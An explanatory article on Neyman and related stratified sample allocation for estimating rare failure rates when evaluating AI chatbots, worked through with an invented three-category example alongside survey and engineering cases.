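# Allocating evaluation samples across categories to estimate rare failure probabilities

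## What is estimated and how categories enter

Sample allocation is the division of a fixed number of test runs among categories of input. For example, an evaluator may have 10,000 runs to test a chatbot before its release. Most requests the chatbot will receive are harmless and almost never lead to a bad answer. A smaller group concerns health, law or money, and bad answers are more common there. A very small group asks for help with something dangerous, and the chatbot answers these requests badly fairly often. If the evaluator copies the mix of real traffic, the dangerous requests get only a handful of runs. The evaluator can instead use a different mix and correct for the difference afterwards. How the mix should differ from real traffic depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

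The theory comes from survey statistics, and its classical rule dates from 1934. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) applies it to evaluating machine-learning models. In the paper's setting, the evaluator has a large pool of inputs and knows the class or subject area of each one, but must pay for a label, a human rating or a simulator call to learn how the model did on it. The evaluator must therefore decide how many labels to buy and how to divide them among the categories.

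Rare failures matter because widely used systems handle many requests. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would occur thousands of times a day.

### Strata, weights and failure rates

Before sampling, the evaluator sorts all inputs into non-overlapping categories, or strata. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, lists task, language, difficulty, safety category and deployment context among the possible ways to sort them. Each stratum h has a weight w_h, the share of real inputs that fall in it, and the weights add up to 1. The evaluator treats the weights as known, usually from logs of real use.

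The stratum failure rate p_h is the probability that a random input from stratum h, run once, produces a failure. The words "run once" are needed because a language model chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same request safely many times before it answers harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found requests for which a harmful output appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. So p_h averages over two kinds of chance, the choice of input and the choice of output. The overall failure rate is the weighted sum of the stratum failure rates:

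P = Σ w_h p_h

The following example, which is invented, has three strata.

| Stratum | Weight w_h | Failure rate p_h | Contribution w_h p_h | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 0.900 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 5.7% |
| Sensitive advice | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000099 | 62.7% |
| Hazardous requests | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.000050 | 31.6% |
| All requests | 1.000 | | P = 0.000158 | 100% |

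In this example, about one request in 6,300 leads to a failure. Hazardous requests make up 0.1% of the traffic but cause almost a third of the failures, while everyday requests make up 90% of the traffic and cause few. A real evaluator does not know the failure rates in advance, but the example includes them so that readers can calculate how well any plan would do.

Real categories can be even smaller. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% show possible heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. A message can fall into more than one of these groups. To use them as strata, an evaluator would have to assign each message to exactly one group and put all remaining traffic in another.

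### The weighted estimate

Let n_h be the number of runs that the evaluator gives to stratum h. These numbers are the allocation, and they add up to the budget n. If x_h of the n_h runs fail, the observed failure rate in the stratum is x_h/n_h, and the weighted estimate of P is

P̂ = Σ w_h (x_h/n_h)

Hait distinguishes the target distribution, which defines what the evaluator estimates, from the sampling policy, which determines where the observations come from. The two are easy to confuse, but the formula keeps them separate, with the weights w_h as the target distribution and the shares n_h/n as the sampling policy.

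Suppose the evaluator gives 5,000 runs to everyday requests, 3,000 to sensitive advice and 2,000 to hazardous requests, and sees 0, 3 and 100 failures. The weighted estimate is 0.90 × 0 + 0.099 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000149, close to the true 0.000158. Dividing all 103 failures by all 10,000 runs would give 0.0103, about 65 times the true value, because a fifth of the runs went to requests that make up a thousandth of real traffic.

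The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals P. Each run in stratum h fails with probability p_h, so the expected value of x_h/n_h is p_h. The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so the estimate has expected value Σ w_h p_h = P. *Variance Reduction*, by Botev and Ridder, states the same result for averages of any kind of output. The argument does not depend on the size of n_h, so it holds for every allocation that is fixed beforehand and gives each stratum at least one run. If hazardous requests receive no runs, they have no observed rate to put into the sum. An evaluator who drops their term is estimating 0.000108, about a third less than P, however many runs the other strata receive.

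The inputs tested within a stratum must also be a random draw from the real inputs in that stratum, a condition that published safety tests often do not meet. OpenAI tested each of its three sensitive categories on more than 1,000 conversations, and an updated model behaved as desired in 92% of those about mental health. But OpenAI had selected the conversations for their likelihood of provoking bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so the remaining 8% is not a value of p_h. Weights correct for running too many tests in a category, but not for choosing the hardest cases inside it. The same caution applies to the category scores that OpenAI gives for GPT-5.5 Instant on "challenging prompts", such as 0.934 for violent illicit behaviour.

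### The variance of the estimate

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one experiment. Its variance, the average squared distance from P, measures by how much. A single run in stratum h counts as 1 with probability p_h and as 0 otherwise, and such a variable has variance p_h(1−p_h). The mean of n_h independent runs has that variance divided by n_h. Multiplying the mean by w_h multiplies its variance by w_h². The runs in different strata are independent of each other, so their variances add:

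Var(P̂) = Σ w_h² p_h(1−p_h)/n_h

For the split into 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 runs, everyday requests contribute 1.62 × 10⁻⁹ to the variance, sensitive advice 3.26 × 10⁻⁹ and hazardous requests 0.02 × 10⁻⁹. The total is 4.91 × 10⁻⁹, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.00007. Hazardous requests have the highest failure rate but account for only about half a percent of the variance, partly because they have 2,000 runs and partly because the formula squares their weight of one thousandth. The evaluator cannot change the weights or failure rates but can choose the n_h, and Neyman allocation chooses them to minimize the variance.

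The formula assumes an effectively unlimited supply of inputs. Morikawa and colleagues consider a finite pool in which stratum h holds N_h inputs, each with one fixed outcome, and the evaluator never draws the same input twice. Each term is then also multiplied by (1 − n_h/N_h), which falls to zero when the evaluator has tested every input in the stratum. They multiply out this factor and show that the correction does not depend on the allocation, so the best split stays the same as long as no stratum runs out of inputs.

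### Relative error

A standard error of 0.00007 is large relative to P, which is only 0.000158. The relative error, which is the standard error of an estimate divided by the quantity estimated, is 44%. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) explain why rare events call for this measure in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*. An evaluator who sees no failures and reports a rate of zero is off by only 0.000158 in absolute terms, but that is 100% of P.

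The same paper examines a weakness of relative error. Suppose the evaluator gives everyday requests only 100 runs. In about 999 experiments out of 1,000, none of these runs fails and the stratum adds nothing to the estimate. In the remaining experiment, a single failure adds 0.90/100 = 0.009, which is 57 times the true P. The estimate is unbiased, but its relative error is huge because of an outcome the evaluator will almost certainly never see. Bai and colleagues argue that a criterion based on variance can therefore be too strict. They study importance sampling, in which the analyst draws from an altered distribution that makes the rare event common and then reweights the results. Their alternative criterion requires a high probability that the estimate is close to the truth. They offer it as a complement to relative error and caution that it carries a risk of underestimation.

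### The cost of plain random sampling

The simplest plan ignores categories. The evaluator draws n requests at random from real traffic and reports the fraction that fail. This estimate is also unbiased, with variance P(1−P)/n. Dividing the standard error by P gives a relative error of √((1−P)/(nP)), and since P is tiny this is very nearly 1/√(nP). Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, solve for the number of runs that a relative error of ε requires:

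n ≈ 1/(P ε²)

A relative error of 10% when P is 1 in 10,000 takes 1/(0.0001 × 0.01), or one million, runs. Since nP is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, however rare they are. Liu and colleagues say that an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 requires around a million samples. By the same formula, that would yield about ten failures and a relative error of 32%, so their standard of precision is modest.

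Even 10% is looser than it may sound, because it describes one standard error. When P is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 3.8 million runs to be 95% sure that the estimate is within 10% of P, if the estimate follows a normal distribution. Bai and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it requires 20 million runs.

In the running example, 10,000 plain random runs produce 1.58 failures on average. The estimated failure probability has a relative error of 80%, and there is a 21% chance of seeing no failures. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 633,000 runs. Plain sampling does have the advantage of needing no categories or weights, and Beck and Zuev stress that its accuracy does not depend on how complicated the set of failing inputs is.

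Sorting the inputs into categories does little by itself to reduce the variance when failures are rare. Under proportional allocation, each stratum receives a share of the budget equal to its weight, here 9,000, 990 and 10 runs. Botev and Ridder show that the variance is then never larger than under plain random sampling. It is lower by Σ w_h (p_h − P)²/n, which depends on how far apart the stratum failure rates are. When all the rates are small, these squared differences are tiny. In the example, the variance falls by only 1.6%, which lowers the relative error from 80% to 79%. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) similarly remarks that stratified sampling has brought substantial gains on structured benchmarks but often marginal ones on noisy or highly imbalanced real-world data. With the same budget and categories, an unoptimised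 split of 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 runs reaches a relative error of 44%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from sampling the categories in proportions that differ from the real mix.

### Four goals

A relative error of 44% or 79% measures how well a plan estimates P, but an evaluator may have a different goal. Hait warns that a procedure can be efficient for one objective and inefficient for another, and chooses the kind of guarantee before settling the allocation. Four goals are common.

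The evaluator may want to estimate the average failure rate P, for instance to forecast the number of failures in a day of real use. Another goal is an upper bound that P very probably does not exceed, which is most useful when the test has produced no failures. If each output has a severity score for how bad it is, the evaluator may instead want an extreme quantile, the score that outputs exceed with a given tiny probability. Jonsson and Lelong (2021), in *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design*, call this the inverse problem because it starts from the probability and solves for the score. The evaluator may also want to find as many failing inputs as possible to fix the failures, which is a different task from measuring their rate. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), more runs per prompt roughly doubled the number of prompts known to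 make the language model Qwen fail, while its overall rate of unsafe responses hardly changed.

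## Neyman allocation for a failure rate

To minimize the variance of the weighted estimate with n runs, Neyman allocation gives each stratum runs in proportion to w_h σ_h, where σ_h = √(p_h(1−p_h)) is the standard deviation of a single run in stratum h:

n_h = n w_h σ_h / Σ w_k σ_k

The variance of the estimate is then (Σ w_h σ_h)²/n.

Statisticians named this rule after Jerzy Neyman, who presented it to the Royal Statistical Society in 1934, but the Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow had published it in 1923. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, note that Neyman did not cite Tschuprow and charitably interpret this as an oversight. They think Neyman's paper had more influence because it gave survey-takers a procedure they could follow, whereas Tschuprow's results were abstract and remote from practice.

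Neyman (1934) describes a survey of the Polish working class that sampled whole districts. Suppose workers make up 60% of the people in one group of districts and 5% in another. It would be unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts from both groups, but Neyman advises against leaving out the second group, because it could be large enough to contain as many workers as the first. Similarly, everyday requests in the running example rarely fail, but there are too many of them for the evaluator to ignore.

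### Derivation

Neyman's proof splits the variance into three terms. For an unlimited supply of inputs, and with σ̄ = Σ w_h σ_h as the average standard deviation, the split is Var(P̂) = A + B − C, where

A = Σ w_h σ_h² / n

B = Σ n_h (w_h σ_h/n_h − σ̄/n)²

C = Σ w_h (σ_h − σ̄)² / n

Multiplying out the squares confirms the identity. Only B depends on the allocation. B is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero exactly when w_h σ_h/n_h equals σ̄/n in every stratum, which is Neyman's rule. The variance is then A − C = σ̄²/n. Under proportional allocation, B equals C, so the variance is A. Switching from proportional to Neyman allocation therefore reduces the variance by C, which measures how much the standard deviations differ between strata.

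A Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimizing a quantity under a constraint, leads to the same rule and shows what the optimum balances. The evaluator minimizes Σ w_h² σ_h²/n_h + λ(Σ n_h − n). Setting the derivative with respect to n_h to zero gives

w_h² σ_h² / n_h² = λ

The left side is approximately how much one more run in stratum h would lower the variance. At the optimum this amount is the same in every stratum, because otherwise moving a run from a stratum with a smaller amount to one with a larger amount would lower the variance. Taking square roots shows that n_h is proportional to w_h σ_h, and the budget fixes λ.

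### The square-root rule

When failures are rare, 1 − p_h is close to 1 and σ_h is close to √p_h. Neyman allocation then gives each stratum runs in proportion to w_h √p_h, so the number of runs per unit of traffic grows with the square root of the failure rate.

In the running example, sensitive advice fails 100 times as often as everyday requests. With 10,000 runs, the rule allocates 51 runs per percent of traffic to everyday requests and 510 to sensitive advice, ten times as many. Hazardous requests fail 5,000 times as often as everyday requests and get about 69 times as many runs per percent of traffic.

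Ten times the density is enough because extra runs have diminishing returns. If the evaluator samples both strata equally densely, one more run on sensitive advice lowers the variance 100 times as much as one more everyday run. But this benefit falls with the square of the density, so at ten times the density, one more run lowers the variance by the same amount in either stratum. At 100 times the density, one more run on sensitive advice would lower the variance only a hundredth as much as one more everyday run.

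Sampling each stratum in proportion to its share of all failures, w_h p_h, is no more precise than plain random sampling. In the example, it would give hazardous requests almost a third of the runs. Substituting n_h = n w_h p_h/P into the variance formula gives (P/n) Σ w_h(1−p_h), which equals P(1−P)/n, the variance of plain random sampling. The square-root rule lies halfway between proportional allocation, which ignores the failure rates, and this allocation, which weights them too heavily.

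### The three allocations compared

The standard deviations in the example are 0.00316 for everyday requests, 0.0316 for sensitive advice and 0.218 for hazardous requests. Multiplying each by its weight gives 0.002846, 0.003129 and 0.000218, which add up to 0.006193. The Neyman shares are therefore 46.0%, 50.5% and 3.5%, and n times the variance is 0.006193², or 0.0000384.

| Allocation of 10,000 runs | Everyday | Sensitive | Hazardous | n × variance | Relative error | Runs needed for a relative error of 10% |
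|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 | 990 | 10 | 0.000155 | 79% | 622,500 |
| Equal | 3,334 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.0000538 | 46% | 215,600 |
| Neyman | 4,595 | 5,053 | 352 | 0.0000384 | 39% | 153,600 |

Neyman allocation halves the relative error of proportional allocation, or matches its precision with a quarter of the runs. The improvement comes mainly from moving about 4,000 runs from everyday requests to sensitive advice. Hazardous requests receive only 352 runs because their weight is so small that a rough estimate of their rate is enough to estimate P. The earlier split of 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 runs had a relative error of 44% because it gave hazardous requests too many runs.

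Each stratum's share of the remaining variance equals its share of the runs. Everyday requests therefore account for 46% of the variance, although they cause only 5.7% of the failures. As with the earlier plan of only 100 everyday runs, the evaluator will usually not see this part of the variance, because in about 95 of 100 experiments none of the 4,595 everyday runs fails.

This affects the reported standard error. The usual variance estimate uses the observed spread in each stratum, and Cochran (1977) notes in *Sampling Techniques* that it requires at least two units from every stratum. For rare failures, two runs are far too few to be informative. Even with thousands of everyday runs, the observed spread is zero if none fails, and the reported standard error then omits nearly half of the true variance.

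### How flat the optimum is

The evaluator does not know the failure rates and has to plan with guesses. Fortunately, moderate errors cost little. Let a_h be the share of the budget that stratum h receives and a*_h its Neyman share. Dividing Neyman's term B by the minimum variance gives the proportion by which the variance exceeds the minimum:

Σ (a_h − a*_h)² / a_h

Because the formula squares the differences, small departures from the best shares add very little variance to the estimate. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the guessed failure rates, since a guess that is four times too high only doubles the standard deviation. If every guess is too high by the same factor, the shares hardly change, because they depend on the ratios between the rates.

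If the evaluator misjudges one stratum by a factor of k and has the others right, the variance rises by a proportion of a*_h(1 − a*_h)(√k + 1/√k − 2). Since a*_h(1 − a*_h) is at most a quarter, a factor of 4 adds at most 12.5% to the variance, and a factor of 10 at most 37%. Errors in opposite directions are more harmful. The effects in the example with 10,000 runs are as follows.

| Rates the evaluator assumes | Relative error |
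|---|---|
| All correct | 39% |
| Hazardous rate wrong by a factor of 10 | 40% |
| Everyday rate wrong by a factor of 4 | 42% |
| Everyday rate wrong by a factor of 10 | 46% |
| Everyday and sensitive rates wrong by a factor of 4 in opposite directions | 49% |
| Everyday and sensitive rates wrong by a factor of 10 in opposite directions | 67% |

All of these are better than the 79% of proportional allocation. As Neyman warned, a bad enough guess can still be worse than proportional allocation. In the example, this happens when the evaluator underestimates the everyday rate by a factor of more than about 200. Such an error is quite possible, because a category that has never failed in testing can have a failure rate of one in a thousand or one in ten million. Neyman recommended proportional allocation when surveyors cannot estimate the spread within strata beforehand.

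A cautious evaluator can also mix proportional and Neyman allocation. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, which reports applications at the French statistics office INSEE, studies such mixes. It proves that there is a flat region near the optimum and finds that the customary half-and-half mix is not always the most effective. In the running example, the relative error is 43% with the half-and-half mix and 40% with one quarter proportional and three quarters Neyman. Most of the gain over proportional allocation therefore comes from the first half of the move toward Neyman.

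### Unequal costs

Some runs cost more than others, because an answer about a dangerous subject may need an expert to check it, while an automatic check may be enough for an everyday answer. If a run in stratum h costs c_h and the total budget is C, the best allocation makes the number of runs in each stratum proportional to w_h σ_h/√c_h.

Cochran proves this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two sums of squares is at least the square of the sum of products. Applied to the variance and the cost, it gives

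(Σ w_h² σ_h²/n_h)(Σ c_h n_h) ≥ (Σ w_h σ_h √c_h)²

The right side does not depend on the allocation. The two sides are equal only when n_h is proportional to w_h σ_h/√c_h. This allocation therefore gives the smallest variance for a fixed cost and the smallest cost for a fixed variance.

The square root of the cost is easy to omit from the rule. The blog post *Neyman Allocation, only exact* divides by the cost itself. Cochran's textbook, SAS's software manual *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, and Wright (2019), in *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints*, all divide by its square root.

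Dividing by the cost instead of its square root matters when costs differ widely. Suppose a hazardous run costs 25 times as much as any other, and the evaluator can pay for 10,000 ordinary runs. The correct rule gives about 4,028 runs on everyday requests, 4,429 on sensitive advice and 62 on hazardous requests, with a relative error of 45%. Dividing by the plain cost cuts the hazardous runs to 14 and raises the relative error to 53%. Ignoring the costs and keeping the original Neyman shares also gives 53%. The two errors are equal for any set of costs, because both allocations have the variance (Σ w_h σ_h)(Σ w_h σ_h c_h)/C.

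### Whole numbers and limits on stratum sizes

Neyman's formula rarely gives whole numbers. In the example it gives 4,595.52, 5,052.57 and 351.92 runs. All three round up, so the total is 10,001, one more than the budget.

Tommy Wright of the US Census Bureau developed algorithms that avoid rounding. When all runs cost the same, the procedure first gives every stratum one run. It then gives each further run to the stratum with the largest value of

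w_h σ_h / √(n_h(n_h + 1))

where n_h is the number of runs the stratum has so far. The square of this value is exactly the amount by which the next run would lower the variance, since 1/n_h − 1/(n_h + 1) = 1/(n_h(n_h + 1)). Within a stratum each run helps less than the one before, so always taking the largest available reduction leads to the best total. In the example the surplus run comes off everyday requests, which leaves 4,595, 5,053 and 352.

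The correction is negligible with budgets of this size. *Neyman Allocation, only exact* says that rounding would almost never matter much, and that the United States uses the exact method to divide House seats among the states. Rounding can matter when a stratum's share is close to zero. With only ten runs, it gives 5, 5 and 0, which drops the hazardous requests and biases the estimate. The exact method gives 4, 5 and 1.

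When units cost different amounts, the exact algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best allocation within the budget. Wright gives an example with three strata, costs of $4, $1 and $9 per unit and a budget of $55. Rounding the formula's answer gives four units from each stratum, which costs $56. At each step, the exact algorithm adds the unit that reduces variance most per dollar, and it stops when the next unit would exceed the budget. It ends with 4, 4 and 3 units, which cost $47 and give a variance of 106,294. No allocation costing $47 or less has a lower variance, but an allocation of 4, 3 and 4 units costs exactly $55 and has a variance of 90,127. Wright acknowledges this limitation. An evaluator with expensive runs should check whether another allocation within the budget would use the leftover money to lower the variance.

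A category may also have a minimum or maximum number of runs. In *allocation*, Raim (2025) describes free software for Wright's algorithms that accepts such limits. The procedure starts each stratum at its minimum instead of at one unit, and skips any stratum that has reached its maximum. In one of Raim's examples, with ten units and three strata, the limits raise the variance to about 10% above that of the fractional Neyman solution.

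Limits on the allocation often increase the relative error even less, because the error changes little near the optimum. If a policy requires at least 1,000 hazardous runs in the running example, the evaluator fixes that number and divides the other 9,000 by Neyman's rule. The relative error rises from 39% to 40%. It also rises to 40% if experts can judge only 100 hazardous runs.

### Limits of the rule

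Neyman allocation lowers the variance by a constant factor, but the standard error still shrinks only as 1/√n. Reducing the relative error from 39% to about 20% takes 40,000 runs instead of 10,000. Ho, Owen and Pan (2025), in *Quasi-Monte Carlo with one categorical variable*, model the variance within a stratum as τn^(−ρ), where ρ is 1 for ordinary random sampling. They show that planning the allocation with the wrong ρ worsens the constant but not the rate of improvement. They raise ρ by replacing independent random points with points that cover the input space more evenly. This works best when the output varies smoothly with numerical inputs, but a written request is not numerical and a pass-or-fail verdict does not vary smoothly.

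The rule is also optimal only for P. In the example, its estimate of the failure rate has a relative error of 23% for hazardous requests but 466% for everyday requests. An evaluator who must report a rate for each category needs a different split. The same problem arises when measuring several kinds of failure, since an allocation that works well for dangerous instructions may work badly for invented medical facts. Neyman found the adjustment useful in the Polish survey because all the quantities of interest rose and fell with the number of workers in a district. He advised against it when surveyors do not yet know what they will want to measure.

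The most serious difficulty is that the formula requires the failure rates, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. An evaluator can estimate them from a first batch of runs or guess them from a score that is easier to obtain. Engineers have long used computationally demanding simulations to estimate the probability of rare failures, and they have used both methods.

### Uses in engineering

*Aerodynamic Risk Assessment using Parametric, Three-Dimensional Unstructured, High-Fidelity CFD and Adaptive Sampling* (Ji and Wang, 2021) estimates the probability that an airliner's lift coefficient, a measure of the lift its shape produces, exceeds 0.9 when the wing shape and flight conditions vary at random. Each run was a full simulation of the airflow. None of the first 100 simulations produced a coefficient above 0.9, so the observed rates were all zero and useless for Neyman's formula.

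Ji and Wang fitted a linear model to the 100 results and used it to predict the lift for 10 million random designs and conditions. They divided the predictions into 102 strata and weighted each stratum by its share of the predictions. To guess the failure rates, they assumed that the linear model's errors follow a Laplace distribution. Under this assumption, the actual lift had a substantial chance of exceeding 0.9 when the predicted lift was just below it, and a smaller chance when the prediction was lower. They applied Neyman's rule to these guesses and placed 99 further simulations in strata 19 to 57. They report that the method took hundreds of times less computation than plain random sampling.

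Part of this saving depends on assuming that the lowest stratum, which held 86% of the probability, has a failure rate of zero. Ji and Wang assumed this because the stratum's predicted lift was so far below the threshold. If the linear model is badly wrong somewhere in that stratum, the estimate of P is too low and the 99 extra runs cannot reveal the error. An evaluator who excludes everyday requests because a classifier rates them as safe takes the same risk.

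Network engineers sometimes have better grounds for leaving out a stratum. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2025), in *A novel stratified sampler with unbalanced refinement for network reliability assessment*, study power grids and water systems whose components fail independently. They group the network's possible states by the number of failed components and calculate each stratum's weight exactly. If the network cannot fail until at least five components have failed, the strata with fewer failures need no runs. For complex networks, however, they find this minimum with a genetic algorithm, a search method that could miss a smaller combination of failures that would bring down the network. The best sample sizes for the remaining strata depend on unknown failure probabilities, so they use an approximation. They also prove that dividing a stratum more finely never increases the variance under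 proportional or optimal allocation.

Xu and Spence (2025), in *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis*, do not use Neyman's rule. They estimate the probabilities that a steel high-rise in strong wind exceeds various limits, and they must use the same set of simulations for all the limits. They form strata from a quantity that is quick to compute and closely related to the building's response, then run an equal number of computationally intensive simulations in each stratum. They must also use the quick-to-compute quantity to estimate the stratum weights. They calculate that estimating a weight of 0.001 to within 10% takes about 100,000 evaluations of this quantity, which for the hazardous requests in the running example would mean sorting 100,000 logged requests.

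Equal allocation requires no guesses about failure rates. With H strata, its variance is at most H times the Neyman minimum, whatever the failure rates are. Proportional allocation has no such limit. In the running example, the variance is 1.4 times the minimum under equal allocation and four times the minimum under proportional allocation.

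## When oversampling a rare category pays

A category can be rare because users seldom send such requests, or because such requests seldom lead to a failure. When an evaluator uses the square-root rule to estimate P, the number of runs per unit of traffic depends only on the category's failure rate, not on its weight.

Suppose requests in Icelandic make up 0.1% of traffic and fail as often as all other requests. Their proportional share of 10,000 runs is ten, which is also the best number for estimating P. Giving them 1,000 runs would raise the variance by 11%, because the other 99.9% of traffic would have fewer runs. Hazardous requests in the running example also make up 0.1% of traffic, but they fail 316 times as often as the average request, so Neyman allocation gives them 352 runs.

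Elliott's *Introduction to Sampling and Weighting* lists the valid reasons for departing from proportional allocation: a need for precise figures on particular subgroups, differences in cost, and known differences in variance. Without one of these, oversampling is inefficient. Ho and colleagues describe an exception. When they use evenly spread sampling points, oversampling the smallest categories helps even if all categories are equally variable, but those points do not suit pass-or-fail verdicts on written requests.

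### The largest possible gain

Let A_h be the share of all failures that occur in stratum h, which is w_h p_h/P. Compared with proportional allocation, the best allocation reduces the variance by the proportion

1 − (Σ √(A_h w_h))²

*Geographic Oversampling for Race/Ethnicity Using Data from the 2010 U.S. Population Census* (Kalton and Chen, 2014) uses this formula for the average of a quantity among members of a minority group. The formula also applies to the rate of a rare failure, where the variance is close to P/n under proportional allocation and to (Σ w_h √p_h)²/n under Neyman allocation. Since p_h = A_h P/w_h, each term w_h √p_h equals √(A_h w_h P), and dividing the Neyman variance by the proportional variance gives (Σ √(A_h w_h))².

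The sum equals 1 when every stratum's share of the failures matches its share of the traffic, and then no gain is possible. In the running example, the three terms are 0.226, 0.249 and 0.018. They add up to 0.493, whose square is 0.243, so the largest possible gain is about 76%.

The gain from oversampling nearly disappears if most failures occur in the common category. Suppose everyday requests fail at a rate of 0.001 instead of 0.00001, and the other rates stay the same. Everyday requests then account for 86% of all failures. Hazardous requests still fail 50 times as often as any other category, but the best allocation reduces the variance by only 3.5%.

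With two strata and rare failures, the gain cannot exceed the share of failures in the stratum with the higher failure rate. If the evaluator separates hazardous requests from everything else, that share is 32% and the gain is 29%. If the evaluator instead combines hazardous requests and sensitive advice into one stratum, the share is 94% and the gain is 72%. Keeping all three strata separate adds only four percentage points to the gain.

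In *Sampling Rare Populations*, Kalton and Anderson (1986) conclude that oversampling brings sizeable gains only if the oversampled strata have a high concentration of cases and contain a substantial proportion of all cases. In their calculations for a condition that affects 5% of a population, oversampling a stratum where half of the people have the condition reduces the variance by 15% if that stratum contains only half of all cases. Oversampling a less concentrated stratum, where 30% have the condition, reduces the variance by 51% if it contains 90% of all cases.

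### Gains in practice

Kalton and Chen calculated how much oversampling reduces variance in surveys of four minority groups in the United States. They sorted census blocks into strata by the percentage of residents who belonged to the group being surveyed. The best allocation reduced the variance by 39% to 45% with 2010 data, compared with 47% to 53% for 1990. Oversampling by region alone reduced it by only about 4% to 8%, so the choice of categories mattered a great deal. Moving the boundaries between the density strata usually made little difference.

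These figures apply when a full interview costs no more than the short one used to check whether a person belongs to the group. When a full interview costs 20 times as much, the gains fall to between 4% and 26%. In a block where most residents belong to the group, most contacts lead to a full interview, so sampling there becomes expensive.

This problem is small when failures are rare. Suppose a run that fails costs 20 times as much as any other, because an expert has to study the failure. Even on hazardous requests, only one run in 20 fails, so most runs remain cheap. The largest gain in the running example falls only from 76% to 75%.

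A smaller saving can still be worthwhile in a large survey. *Using Auxiliary Sample Frame Information for Optimum Sampling of Rare Populations* (Barron, Davern and colleagues, 2015) examines the US National Immunization Survey, which covers children aged 19 to 35 months. Market-research companies sell lists of households likely to include a child of a given age, but these contain errors and omissions. Treating the listed households as a separate stratum could cut costs by more than 10%. For the same precision, the best allocation needed a smaller total sample but more interviews with families in the target group.

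Outdated information reduces the gains from oversampling. Kalton and Chen note that as neighborhoods change after a census, oversampling can eventually make an estimate less precise. AI evaluators face a similar risk when they allocate runs using failure rates from an older model. If the developer has since trained the model to handle hazardous requests better, evaluators will allocate too many runs to those requests.

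### The cost of a wrong guess

Optimal allocation relies on stratum variances that, as Mendelson (2023) points out, are not always known exactly. An evaluator might believe the failure rates in the running example when in fact all three strata fail at the same rate. Every stratum then has the same standard deviation, and proportional allocation is best. If a_h is the share of the budget that stratum h receives, the variance exceeds that of proportional allocation by the factor

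Σ w_h²/a_h

For the Neyman shares of 46.0%, 50.5% and 3.5%, this factor is about 1.78, so the 10,000 runs are only as informative as 5,600 runs on a random sample of real traffic. If all categories share a failure rate of 0.000158, the relative error is 106%, compared with 80% under proportional allocation.

The loss comes from weighting the runs unequally. In the weighted estimate, a run in stratum h counts w_h/a_h times as much as it would in a plain average. This multiplier is 1.96 for everyday requests, 0.20 for sensitive advice and 0.03 for hazardous requests. The multipliers average 1 over all runs, and the factor Σ w_h²/a_h equals 1 plus their variance.

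The half-and-half mix of proportional and Neyman allocation reduces this loss from a factor of 1.78 to 1.22. It also keeps every multiplier at or below 2, so the variance is at most twice that of proportional allocation, whatever the failure rates are.

With a large multiplier, one failure can also change the estimate a great deal. Under Neyman allocation, a single failure among the 4,595 everyday runs adds 0.90/4,595, or 0.000196, which is more than the true P. If the evaluator sampled in proportion to each stratum's share of failures, everyday requests would get only 570 runs, and one failure among them would add ten times the true P.

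Moving a failure out of the everyday stratum would bias the estimate, even if the evaluator suspects that the request was really hazardous and belonged in another stratum, where it would count only a 69th as much. The everyday stratum's weight includes the requests that the sorting procedure places there by mistake, and their failures are part of the stratum's failure rate. If the procedure is poor, the evaluator should correct it for all requests, recalculate the weights and draw a new sample.

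### A separate figure for each category

An evaluator who wants to publish a failure rate for every category has good reason to oversample the rarely used ones. Ten hazardous runs are enough for proportional allocation, but they usually produce at most one failure, which is a poor basis for a published rate.

The relative error of a stratum's observed failure rate is √((1−p_h)/(n_h p_h)). To make it equal in every stratum, the evaluator must allocate runs in proportion to (1−p_h)/p_h, or approximately 1/p_h. This allocation does not depend on the strata's weights, and it gives the most runs to the safest strata. For a relative error of 10% in each stratum of the running example, hazardous requests need 1,900 runs, sensitive advice 99,900 and everyday requests about 10 million.

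The following table shows the relative errors for five ways to divide 10,000 runs.

| Allocation | Runs: everyday / sensitive / hazardous | Everyday rate | Sensitive rate | Hazardous rate | Overall rate P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 / 990 / 10 | 333% | 100% | 138% | 79% |
| Neyman | 4,595 / 5,053 / 352 | 466% | 44% | 23% | 39% |
| Equal | 3,334 / 3,333 / 3,333 | 548% | 55% | 8% | 46% |
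| Square root of weight | 7,326 / 2,430 / 244 | 369% | 64% | 28% | 46% |
| Equal relative error | 9,899 / 99 / 2 | 318% | 318% | 308% | 222% |

Equalizing the relative errors makes every estimate useless in this case. The everyday failure rate is so low that even all 10,000 runs would leave its estimate with a relative error of 316%, so the evaluator would do better to accept an imprecise estimate there and use the runs in categories where they can make the estimates more precise.

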